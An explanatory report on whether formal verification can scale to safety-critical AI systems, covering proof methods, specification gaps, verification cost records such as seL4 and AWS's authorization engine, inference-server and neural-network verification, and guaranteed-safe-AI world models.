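# Feasibility of large-scale formal verification for safety-critical AI systems

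## What a machine-checked proof about software shows

Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a system meets a written specification in every case the model of the system covers. Engineers have applied it to compilers, operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and computer hardware. Testing, the usual alternative, checks whether a program gives the expected results on some inputs. It can reveal errors but rarely rule them out, because most programs have far more possible inputs than anyone can try. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes informal proofs, which have to convince an intelligent, skeptical human, from formal proofs, which have enough detail, in a precise enough system of rules, for a computer to check them.

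### Program, specification, proof, checker

A small example has all four parts. The beginner's guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, sets as its first exercise a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers. One solution is:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (c: int)
  ensures c >= a && c >= b
  ensures c == a || c == b
{
  if a >= b { return a; } else { return b; }
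}
```

The line between the braces is the program. The two `ensures` lines are the specification, which requires the result to be at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. The proof has one case for each outcome of the program's test. If a ≥ b, the program returns a, which is one of the inputs and at least as large as both. If a < b, it returns b, and the same reasoning applies with a and b swapped. Together, the two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible pairs of inputs. The checker is the software that confirms each step, and for a function this simple, Dafny also finds the proof without help.

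A tutorial for OpenJML, a verifier for Java, includes the same function for four numbers, with a copying error. One line compares b with c when it should compare b with d. Given 1, 3, 2 and 5, the faulty program returns 3. A tester finds the error only if the test inputs happen to be in the right order, whereas the verifier rejects the program and points to the line.

Suppose `Max` lacks its second `ensures` line. A program that returns the larger number plus one then passes. If the first line is missing instead, a program that always returns `a` passes. In both cases the proof is valid but the program is wrong. *Dafny Basics*, a set of University of Maryland course notes, describes a real example. An exam asked for a function that takes a list and returns a sorted list. One student's program returned 1, 2, 3 whatever the input, and the examiners had to give it full credit.

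Verifying a function's callers exposes some gaps of this kind. When one function calls another, Dafny verifies the caller using only the called function's specification, not its code. The Dafny guide specifies an absolute-value function only as returning something non-negative, which a program that always returns 0 also satisfies. The gap shows up when a caller tries to prove that the absolute value of 3 is 3 and fails. But nothing calls a system's outermost function, so the checker can't detect a gap in its specification, and people have to find it by reading or testing.

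### Three families of method

The methods differ mainly in how much of the proof a person has to supply.

Model checking requires the least work from the user, who describes the system as a finite set of states with transitions between them and writes the desired property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The tool then searches every state and, if the property fails, returns a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. In *Model Checking*, Clarke, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for the method, names state explosion as its main disadvantage. The number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components. For example, twenty independent components with ten states each have 10^20 joint states.

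Remedies exist, but how much they help depends on the structure of the system. Donaldson (2026), a personal account of twelve years in formal methods and a later move to testing, gives the example of symmetry, where a search can treat interchangeable processes as one. If every process in a network connects to every other, this can shrink the search by a factor that grows factorially with the number of processes. In a ring the factor grows only linearly, and without symmetry there is no reduction. For software with unbounded data, most interesting questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in all cases.

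A second family combines annotations with automatic solvers. The programmer writes specifications and hints into the program, and a tool such as Dafny, F* or Verus turns them into logical formulas. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver then searches for values that make a formula true. The tool submits the negation of the claim it has to prove, so if no values satisfy the negation, the claim holds.

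*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works through a loop that scans a list of numbers and keeps a running upper bound. Verus cannot prove this loop correct on its own. The programmer has to add a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. Here, the invariant is that the bound is at least as large as every element seen so far. The solver then has to prove that the invariant holds on entry, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the specification on exit. The formula for the second of these alone is about 6,000 lines long, because Verus adds many standard axioms.

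Instability stops this family from scaling. Solvers rely on heuristics, and a change with no logical significance, such as renaming a variable, can make a proof that used to succeed run out of time. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran two leading solvers on 60,000 variants of queries, changing only the order of the assertions. At most 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable. With the solver Z3, 29% of hard queries from one kind of model checker were unstable, and harder queries tended to be more unstable overall. The queries came from model checkers, a program-analysis tool and a solver competition, so these rates may not apply to Dafny.

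Even a low rate of brittle proofs causes problems in a large project. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how Amazon Web Services (AWS) used Dafny to rebuild the engine that decides who may access which cloud resource. As the project grew, most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, and the repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days. At worst, the team's checks flagged 41 proof obligations as brittle. The engineers reduced that to 4, largely by hiding definitions from the solver and revealing them by hand where a proof needed them, which shifted some of the work from the solver to the engineers.

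With a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, people have traditionally done most of that work from the start. The user writes the argument step by step and the program checks each step. The state space need not be finite, and the program can check any argument that a person can spell out. Labour limits what can be proved this way. Of the 42,000 lines in CompCert, a verified C compiler that Donaldson cites, about 6,000 are the compiler and 32,000 are the proof that it is correct. Progress is also hard to gauge during such a project, because a subtle flaw in one definition can make a theorem false as stated and force major repairs, and a minor lemma may need extra machinery in every theorem that depends on it. One empirical study that Donaldson cites suggests that proof size grows with the square of statement size.

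### What the specification can cover

Specifications vary in strength. A weak one may require only that the program never crashes. Functional correctness is much stronger. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009), who verified the operating-system kernel seL4, define it as the implementation always strictly following the specification.

The usual way to prove functional correctness is a refinement proof, which shows that a detailed program does only what a simpler, more abstract description allows. The AWS engine, for example, has to decide whether a text matches a pattern with wildcards. The specification is a recursive function of about ten lines that is easy to read but exponentially slow in the worst case. The production version is much faster and takes 220 lines, of which 111 are annotations for the prover that the compiler erases. Chakarov and colleagues proved that the two return the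 same answer on every input. A reviewer can therefore read the specification to learn what the production version does, and if the specification excludes a bad outcome, so does the production version.

Properties of systems that run over time come in two kinds, which Lamport named in 1977. A safety property states that something will not happen, a liveness property states that something must happen, and proving them takes quite different techniques. "Safety" in this technical sense is much narrower than in "AI safety". For example, a server that is switched off satisfies the requirement never to show one customer's data to another. Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), a newsletter essay, makes the general point that a system that does nothing never does anything bad. Useful specifications therefore add a liveness property (every request eventually gets an answer) or a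 deadline. A fixed deadline, such as an answer within 100 milliseconds, counts as a safety property because a finite record is enough to show a breach. To interpret a claim that a system is "proved safe", a reader needs to know which properties the proof covers and whether an idle system would satisfy them.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean: the checker, the specification, and the models of hardware and environment. For seL4, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. The proof of the AWS engine depends on 1,557 lines of assumptions about how Java's standard libraries behave, and on the team's own compiler.

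The assumptions behind a proof can fail in mundane ways. For example, a proof might rely on the fact that adding one to the larger of two integers always gives a number greater than both. This is true of mathematical integers, but on a 64-bit machine, adding one to the largest representable number typically wraps around to a negative number, a case the proof does not cover.

The size of the checker varies enormously between methods. Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in the solver Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, and existing solvers have had bugs. Lean, by contrast, has a minimal proof-checking kernel. According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, Lean users can build on strangers' libraries without trusting them, because the kernel checks those too. Solvers can also produce proofs for a separate program to check. Sundance, a 13,612-line solver by Shah and colleagues,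 does this for every positive result. It gives up some automation in exchange, solving 90.2% of a held-out set of Verus queries within a minute, compared with 95.3% for cvc5.

How much bugs in checkers matter in practice is debatable. Donaldson, who has looked for such bugs, is not fully convinced that they pose a real danger. AWS compared its new engine with the old one on live traffic and found seven mismatches, all of which came from the specification rather than the tools or proofs.

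### Units, and why they do not convert

Estimates of verification effort use five quantities. Lines of code measure the size of the verified program, usually excluding blank lines and comments. Lines of proof measure how much people or machines wrote to make the checker accept the program. The proof-to-code ratio is lines of proof divided by lines of code. A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year, and calendar time is the time from start to finish.

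The ratio of proof to code depends heavily on which lines are counted, though it looks the most solid of these figures. Chakarov and colleagues give 5 to 1 for the AWS engine, compared with 20 to 1 for the first version of seL4. Their table lists 11,570 lines of specification and proof and 2,751 lines of implementation, a ratio of 4.2. Including the library assumptions raises it to 4.8. The ratio is even easier to misread for Cedar, an open-source language for access policies that AWS also developed. AWS lists 5,714 lines of proof and 24,915 lines of production Rust code, apparently a ratio of 0.23. But the proofs are about a separate model of 1,673 lines, which gives a ratio of 3.4, and only random testing connects that model to the Rust code.

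A longer proof can also be a better one. When the AWS team reworked its string-processing module to stabilize its proofs, the proofs grew from 300 lines to 1,100, and the solver's workload on the brittle parts of the code base fell by two orders of magnitude.

Estimating labour from line counts is even riskier. The largest Cedar proof has 4,686 lines and took 18 person-days, or about 260 lines a day. At that rate, one person would have finished the specification and proofs of the AWS authorization engine in about 44 working days, but the project took four calendar years. Part of the gap is because specification, proofs and implementation together took only a third of the effort, while compilation and testing took the rest. The Cedar figure also covers only a single proof, written after the model existed. The paper on the engine has 38 authors, so the project presumably took well over four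 person-years.

Adding people does not shorten a proof project proportionally either. Proof work divides cleanly only where the interfaces between parts stay fixed, and members of the seL4 project, whom Donaldson quotes, report that these interfaces are "rarely small or stable". Ten people may therefore be unable to complete ten person-years of proof work in one year.

### Why AI brought the method back

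People concerned with AI took up formal verification partly because the software around AI models has become critical. An inference server, the software that runs a trained model and returns its answers, may handle many customers on one chip, and failing to isolate them from each other could be very serious. Some researchers want to go much further and prove things about an AI system's effects on the world, an approach called "guaranteed safe AI". The other reason for the interest in verification is that language models have become good at writing proofs. Donaldson dates a sharp improvement to the models of late 2025. A wrong proof from a model wastes time but does little other harm, because the checker rejects it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency based a 2026 funding call on this premise, which it worded as "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The call funds Donaldson's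 own project, Keystone, which aims to produce a verified inference server. The premise holds for proofs but not for specifications, which a model can also get wrong and which no checker can compare with what people wanted.

Formal verification could work at the scale of safety-critical AI systems only if it is practical and enough parties adopt it. People would have to write the specifications, and people or machines would have to find the proofs and keep them current, at a bearable cost and before the system is obsolete. Adoption matters because a verified server protects those who use it but does nothing about a competitor's unverified server, so the benefit depends on what other firms and governments choose. Cost affects adoption as well as practicality, since a proof that takes a month of computing is a much smaller burden on a reluctant firm than one that takes ten years of expert labour.

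## Choosing which parts of an AI system to verify

Claims that people can or cannot verify AI systems are hard to assess without knowing which part of the system the proof would cover. There are roughly four candidates: the ordinary software around the model, the inference server that runs it, the behaviour of the trained network, and the effects of the whole system on the world. They differ enormously in size and in whether anyone knows how to specify them, so an estimate of the effort needed to verify one is of little use for another.

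### The software around the model

A deployed model depends on a lot of software that doesn't involve machine learning, and established verification methods apply to all of it. This software includes an operating-system kernel that keeps programs out of each other's memory, an access-control engine that controls who can read the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and networking code that carries requests and answers.

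Specifications for this software exist or are feasible to write. A kernel's specification describes what each system call may do. For networking code, the specification usually starts as a protocol standard in English, which someone has to formalize. In *Provably safe systems*, a manifesto for building AI on machine-checked proofs, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That property is easy to state, but an attacker with a stolen password does not violate it. A useful specification would also have to cover how people obtain and lose credentials.

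The best-known verified systems have thousands of lines of code. The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of refinement proofs, according to Donaldson. The AWS authorization engine and the CompCert compiler are both smaller. The Linux kernel, which most AI servers run on, has tens of millions of lines, so a team would more plausibly put a small verified component at a critical boundary than verify Linux as it stands. The main open question for this kind of software is how much verification would cost.

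*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. The best-known attack of this type is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes reliable memory does not rule out this attack.

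### The inference server

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token it needs intermediate results about all the earlier ones, which the server caches in GPU memory to avoid recomputing them. Much of a fast server's complexity comes from managing that cache for many users at once. Paged attention stores the cache in fixed-size blocks scattered across memory, with a table that records which blocks belong to which request. Prefix caching reuses stored results when two requests start with the same text. Continuous batching processes many requests together and lets new ones join as others finish.

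The Keystone project, a collaboration between Imperial College London and EPFL in Lausanne, aims to prove that a server with all these optimizations still computes the function that defines the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Donaldson finds inference appealing because such large systems rarely have a clean specification, and this one does. The next token is a well-defined mathematical function of the weights and the preceding tokens. (Servers usually draw the token at random from the probabilities that the network computes, so the specification has to cover the draw too.)

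The refinement proof has to rule out a particular kind of mistake for each optimization. The block table must never direct one user's request to another user's private data. Results reused from a shared prefix must equal what the server would have recomputed. A request's answer must not depend on which other requests were in the batch. The proof can treat the weights as unknown, and would then hold for any weights of the right shape, so proving the serving software correct need not be much harder for a model with a trillion parameters than for one with a million.

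A model's textbook definition uses real numbers, but a GPU uses floating-point numbers and rounds after each operation, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the result. Servers often change that order with the batch size, so the same request can give slightly different numbers and occasionally a different token. A specification for the inference code must either fix the order, which may slow inference, or allow a bounded error, which weakens the claim that batching makes no difference.

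The compiler is another concern, because a proof about an inference server's source code leaves a lot to trust unless it extends to the compiler. Donaldson earlier built GPUVerify, a tool that proves GPU programs free of data races, in which two threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one writes to it. A GPU program may have thousands of threads, but a race always involves two, so GPUVerify analyses an arbitrary pair and makes conservative assumptions about the rest. It handled most of the programs in real benchmark suites, but audiences kept asking Donaldson whether they could trust the GPU compiler. Random testing then revealed more than 50 bugs in compilers for OpenCL, a GPU programming language, most of them in commercial products. A later tool for graphics compilers found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver that the team tried. These tests are several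 years old and did not cover today's AI compilers.

Functional correctness also doesn't cover everything customers want from a server. Preventing denial of service requires a separate liveness property or deadline, and correct answers guarantee only part of the isolation between customers. With prefix caching, for example, a reply can arrive faster if another customer recently sent the same opening text, so someone who measures response times could learn that the text had been sent, even though every answer is correct.

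The size of the task depends on how much of a real server the team wants to reproduce. Llama2.c, a minimal inference program by Andrej Karpathy, is about 700 lines of C, whereas vLLM, a widely used open-source server, has well over 100,000 lines. Keystone started in 2026 and is still at the planning stage. GPUVerify is a precedent, but it checked only for data races in individual GPU programs.

### The trained network

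Verifying a network's behaviour means proving that its output has a given property for every input in some set. Researchers study local robustness most. A network is locally robust around an image it classifies correctly if it gives the same answer for every image within a small distance ε, for instance every image in which each pixel differs by at most ε.

Most verifiers work by bounding the values that each layer can take. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example of why this is hard. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds y₁ and y₂ to get 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only the intervals for y₁ and y₂ bounds this sum between −4 and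 4. Interval bounds always contain the true values, but they are too loose and get looser with each layer.

A better method, CROWN, writes the bounds as linear functions of the original inputs and is exact for this example. If its bounds are still too loose, a complete verifier splits the problem into cases. A ReLU neuron, the most common kind in this research, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so each neuron gives two cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and in the worst case the number of cases doubles with every neuron. The collision-avoidance networks in a standard test set have 300 neurons each, which allows about 10^90 combinations, but in practice good bounds eliminate nearly all of them.

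Researchers measure progress in neural network verification through an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months, using an AI coding agent to write the code.

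The 94% success rate comes from a selective set of problems, because the entrants propose many of them and vote on which ones count, and each has to fit a time limit. A less selective test gives a better sense of the difficulty. Before the competition, one of the organizers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, 2,994 problems timed out. Training for robustness also makes these networks less accurate. One of them classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and the tool certifies 66% when each pixel may change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For a similar network that has to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%.

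The networks are small by current standards. The largest in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, but it accounts for only 18 of the problems. The test set designed to represent transformers has two networks, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and the networks classify only about 60% of images correctly. Frontier companies mostly do not publish their models' sizes, but DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. That is nearly 5,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and almost nine million times as many as the larger transformer.

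Parameter counts alone overstate the problem, because a network's depth and the precision of its bounds limit verification at least as much as its size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with about a billion weights, using 27 GB of memory on one GPU or half that on each of two, but the network had only one hidden layer. When they split a six-layer network across two GPUs in the same way, the bounds loosened by more than 750 units and became useless. Another way of sharing the work left the bounds unchanged, and they used it to complete a proof for an image classifier with about 3.8 million parameters.

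Most of the proofs also cover very small sets of inputs. In one test set for robot vision, for example, the camera moves by around ten micrometres. Controllers are an exception, because they have few inputs and a specification from physics. Ladner and colleagues include safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables, where the property must hold for every state within the given bounds. Those networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

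Describing the inputs is a further problem for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would have to try every prompt in the worst case. A verifier that analyses the weights can avoid this, but it needs a set of inputs with a compact description, such as all texts that match a pattern.

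Of the competition's test sets, safeNLP comes closest to chatbots. One of its two tasks is to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The tools try to prove that the small network gives the right answer for every point in a box around several rephrasings of one question. The proof does not cover the language model, and a rephrasing that nobody thought of may fall outside the box. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) more ambitiously attempts to certify what individual components of a transformer do across a set of inputs. It targets BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which have roughly 4 million and at least 124 million parameters, and one of its comparisons uses three sets of five paraphrases.

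Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could yet formally specify most of the properties people want from a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the requirement that it never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the world that are not in the network. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from the weights, and none exists for black-box models.

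Finally, "proved" is a weaker claim here than for seL4. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and an early prototype gave 955. The rules do not yet require proofs that a separate program could check, although the organizers name this as a longer-term goal. Many of the algorithms also assume exact real arithmetic, while the networks run in floating point.

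### Effects on the world

Guaranteed safe AI aims for guarantees about outcomes, for example that an AI system will not cause deaths. Dalrymple and colleagues define the approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically what each output of the system would cause. A safety specification defines which of those outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification and should err on the side of caution.

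For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather, the vehicle's other components and the behaviour of other road users. The specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. Monitors in the car would check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, the monitors would hand control to a backup system with fewer rules to satisfy.

An advantage of this framework is that the neural network can remain a black box if a verifier checks each proposed action before the system carries it out. This avoids the gap of several orders of magnitude in network verification, but any safety guarantee then depends entirely on the world model and the specification.

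Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. For the world model, the options range from having none, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to a model that experts have fully audited or that someone has proved to follow from the laws of physics. For the verifier, they range from ad hoc tests to proofs short enough for people to read. For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues want at least a known limit on how much of the system's behaviour remains unchecked.

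Their framework also allows for uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. To guarantee a 99% probability of safety over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about 1 in 100,000. At one step per second, 1,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. Over a full day, the same ε guarantees only a 42% probability of safety.

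An architecture that Dalrymple proposed in 2022 rests on three hypotheses, which are a useful checklist for any plan of this kind:

- Scientific sufficiency: it is feasible to build a world model that captures the critical dynamics accurately enough and that human experts can collectively understand.
- Deontic sufficiency: there are constraints on events in that model, which people can understand and a system can feasibly satisfy, such that satisfying them makes an existential catastrophe very unlikely.
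- Model-checking feasibility: it could become practical, soon enough to matter, to train AI systems whose compliance with those constraints a verified checker can establish with high confidence.

Recent progress in AI-written proofs mainly supports the hypothesis about model checking. It is much weaker evidence for the other two hypotheses, because a prover needs the model and the constraints before it can start.

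Tegmark and Omohundro make the boldest case for provable safety. They argue that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, and that checking a proof takes little computation. One checker they mention, for the proof language Metamath, has only 300 lines of Python. They propose that powerful hardware should run only code with a proof that it is safe, and that dangerous machines such as DNA synthesizers and military drones should check a proof before they act. A terrorist who wanted to release an engineered virus would then have to get past checks at the design software, the data centre, the synthesizer and the drone.

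"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that AI can be controlled only if its safety is proved. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This holds for a finite mathematical model, but a true property may have only proofs that are too long to find, and an adversary may attack in a way that the model leaves out, as with Rowhammer. The argument is a good reason to distrust unproved systems, but it does not show that useful proofs can be found in practice.

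Tegmark and Omohundro want to use neural networks only to discover algorithms, which an AI system would then turn into ordinary, verifiable code. They do not expect to verify the networks themselves, and they consider the inner workings of language models too messy. They argue that a network's advantage is in learning, and that conventional software could do the same job just as efficiently after training. The problem then becomes extracting a program from the network. They concede that an AI system might need human-level general intelligence before it could put its own knowledge into code, which may be too late for safety. A separate interpretability tool might extract the program instead.

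### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

The main objection to this programme is that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Self-driving cars do not come with proofs that they won't crash, either. Such proofs would be extremely valuable with or without AI, so their absence suggests they are very hard to obtain.

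Proving that a new DNA sequence cannot harm people would require predicting its effects on the human body, which is far beyond current simulations. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, an artificially simple bacterium. A simulation also needs data about its starting point. In 2024, scientists at Google published a map of about a millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on the state of human cells. They would infer that state from data and allow for uncertainty.

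A buyer can confirm that a proof about a DNA synthesizer is valid, but it is harder to confirm that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden changes. A customer using a chatbot on someone else's server cannot inspect the machine at all.

Advocates have several replies. One is that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, from which engineers derive approximations for fluids, materials and circuits, so the models exist in principle and people only need to formalize them. I find this reply the least convincing, because the approximations are specific to each application and usually depend on measurements of the fluid, material or circuit itself.

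Engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems. They can design new ones with verification in mind and choose properties that they can state. For example, proving that a DNA sequence is safe for humans is far beyond current science, but Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which mainly requires comparing each order with a list. That is a property of ordinary software and tamper-resistant hardware. It would not stop someone from making a new pathogen that is missing from the list, or from ordering harmless-looking fragments from several suppliers, but it is a useful guarantee and much closer to what people can prove today.

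A cautious model can also make up for some missing detail. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by the set of things they might do, without predicting which they will choose, and requiring the system to be safe in every case. But a very cautious model may rule out almost every useful action. For example, a car that has to be safe whatever pedestrians do could hardly drive through a town.

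Proponents of world models also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair defence of the method against its rivals, but making assumptions explicit doesn't make a model accurate enough. The objection about accuracy seems decisive for now against open-ended guarantees about people, biology or society, but fairly weak against narrow guarantees about machines that engineers have designed for the purpose.

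### Which objections apply where

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software-testing library, raises three objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

One objection is that model weights are intractable. Even a very small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than the tools can usefully handle, and proofs that treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant to the actual system. The competition results largely support this objection for trained networks. The objection about size does not apply to kernels or access control, which contain no weights, or to an inference server, whose proof can hold for all weights. It also barely applies to a checker that examines each proposed action and ignores the network.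 Floating-point arithmetic does make an inference server's specification harder to write, but not impossible.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that someone still has to show that a world model matches reality, and that this effort might be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. This objection is close to the one about physical models, and both are most serious for claims about effects on the world. They apply to trained networks in a milder form, because a box around an image is a crude model of what a camera might see. For kernels and inference servers, the part of the world that matters is mostly the hardware, which is designed and documented, but Rowhammer and the compiler bugs show that a proof's assumptions can still be wrong.

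The remaining objection is that verified software is no substitute for work on AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to outperform conventional programs at the tasks it does best, so a plan to deploy only verified code would be uncompetitive. Limiting AI to tools would not last either, because a user can ask a tool which action to take next and run the answers in a loop. This is a strong objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace networks with code. Kernels and inference servers are no harder to verify as a result, but their proofs have limited value because a verified server runs a dangerous model as correctly as a harmless one.

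The largest public programme in this area, *Safeguarded AI*, has shifted in the direction these objections suggest. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs it, funded more than twenty theory projects on languages for world models, specifications and proofs, then cancelled its plan for a general-purpose workflow that would produce AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. ARIA attributes the change to rapid progress in frontier AI and now wants to demonstrate its tools in cybersecurity, which led it to fund Keystone. A planner who wants results within a few years has good reason to start with the software around the model and the inference server, though the change doesn't prove that guarantees about the world are infeasible.

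| What to verify | Specification | Rough size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software around the model (kernel, access control, networking) | Exists for some components; people can write the rest | Thousands of lines for verified components; tens of millions for Linux | Proved for seL4, CompCert and the AWS engine; cost is the main obstacle |
| Inference server | Clean for the model's function, though rounding needs care; separate specifications needed for timing and availability | About 700 lines for a minimal program; over 100,000 for a production server | Keystone is under way, with no verified server yet |
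| Behaviour of the trained network | Exists for robustness to small changes and for simple controllers; missing for most of what people want from chatbots | From about a hundred parameters to 138 million in the 2026 competition; 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3 | Routine for small networks and narrow input sets; out of reach for frontier language models |
| Effects on the world | Possible for narrow properties, such as refusing listed DNA sequences; missing for "harm" in general | No natural limit; depends on how much of the world the model has to include | Guarantees only relative to simplified models of controlled settings; research stage for anything broader |

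## Reading the cost records of finished projects

Before AI could write proofs, small expert teams verified a handful of substantial systems. The records that several of these teams published are the main evidence on how much work verification takes when people do it. They all concern programs of a few thousand lines, and the figures are harder to compare than they look.

### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel reduced to the mechanisms that need full control of the hardware, such as threads, memory protection and message passing. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, published the proof of its functional correctness in 2009. According to the team's paper, *seL4*, the kernel has 600 lines of assembly code besides its 8,700 lines of C. The whole proof development has about 200,000 lines of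 Isabelle, because it includes frameworks, libraries and tool-generated proofs as well as the 165,000 lines of refinement proofs.

The proof links three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification states what each system call does but leaves some choices open. For instance, the kernel may run any thread that is ready. An executable specification, which the team derived from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, defines how to choose the thread by searching a set of priority queues. The C code implements the same search with pointers and arrays. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one (the design proof) and that the C code refines the executable specification (the code proof). Together, these proofs show that the C code refines the abstract specification.

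Both proofs work by simulation. The team defined a relation between the states of the detailed description and those of the simpler one. They then showed that whenever the detailed description can move from a state s to a state s′, the simpler one can move from any state related to s to some state related to s′. If this holds for every possible move, the detailed description can never do anything the simpler one doesn't allow. The moves include arbitrary actions by user programs, so the result holds for malicious programs too.

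Most of the labour went into invariants, facts about the kernel's data that must hold at all times. For example, the queues of waiting threads are doubly linked lists, and the proof depends on every backward pointer leading to the right place. Any code in the kernel that writes through a pointer might corrupt a list, so checking the scheduler alone isn't enough. The team proved about 80 such invariants. Proving them took 80% of the effort in the design proof, which took almost three times as much effort as the code proof.

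The proof took about 20 person-years over four years. About 9 of these went into language frameworks, proof tools and libraries, and 11 were specific to the kernel. If those 11 person-years divide in the proportions above, the invariants alone took between six and seven. Designing, coding, documenting and testing the kernel took 30 person-months on top of the 20 person-years.

A standard cost model estimates 4 person-years for an ordinary kernel of this size, and a team in Karlsruhe reported about 6 for a comparable one. Klein, Andronick and colleagues conclude in a later retrospective, *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, that verification cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering for embedded systems, but less than full high-assurance certification. The original team expected a similar kernel to need only 6 person-years of proof, or 8 including the kernel itself. This forecast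 assumed people who already had the tools and experience, and a new team should not treat it as a record.

Operating-system developers and verification specialists split the work. In the first phase, the developers built a limited kernel without interrupts while the specialists built their frameworks and libraries. The specialists then wrote the abstract specification and a first version of the design proof while the developers finished the prototype and the C code. In the last phase, the specialists extended the design proof to the full kernel and completed the code proof. They could divide the proof work among themselves because they had designed a method for each major step that let several people work on it.

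The developers also kept changing the kernel to suit the proof. The design proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of them concerned bugs, and the rest made verification easier. The team considered the freedom to make such changes essential to finishing on time. The code proof then uncovered 160 bugs, of which testing, early use and static analysis had also found 16. Most were typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

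Besides the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware, the team assumed that the kernel starts up correctly. The start-up code is about 1,200 lines long, so the proof covers about 7,500 lines of C, and it applies only to a single processor. Later work extended the proof to the compiled binary on one family of ARM processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler. It also added proofs that programs cannot modify or read each other's data without permission, though these still do not rule out leaks through timing. By then the proofs had grown to more than 600,000 lines.

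### CompCert

CompCert, a C compiler from the French research institute Inria, took much less effort. According to Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, the proof guarantees that if the source program cannot do anything undefined, such as reading outside an array, every observable behaviour of the compiled program is one the source program allows. Observable behaviour means input, output, and whether the program terminates. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy this, so testing is still needed to show that CompCert accepts useful ones.

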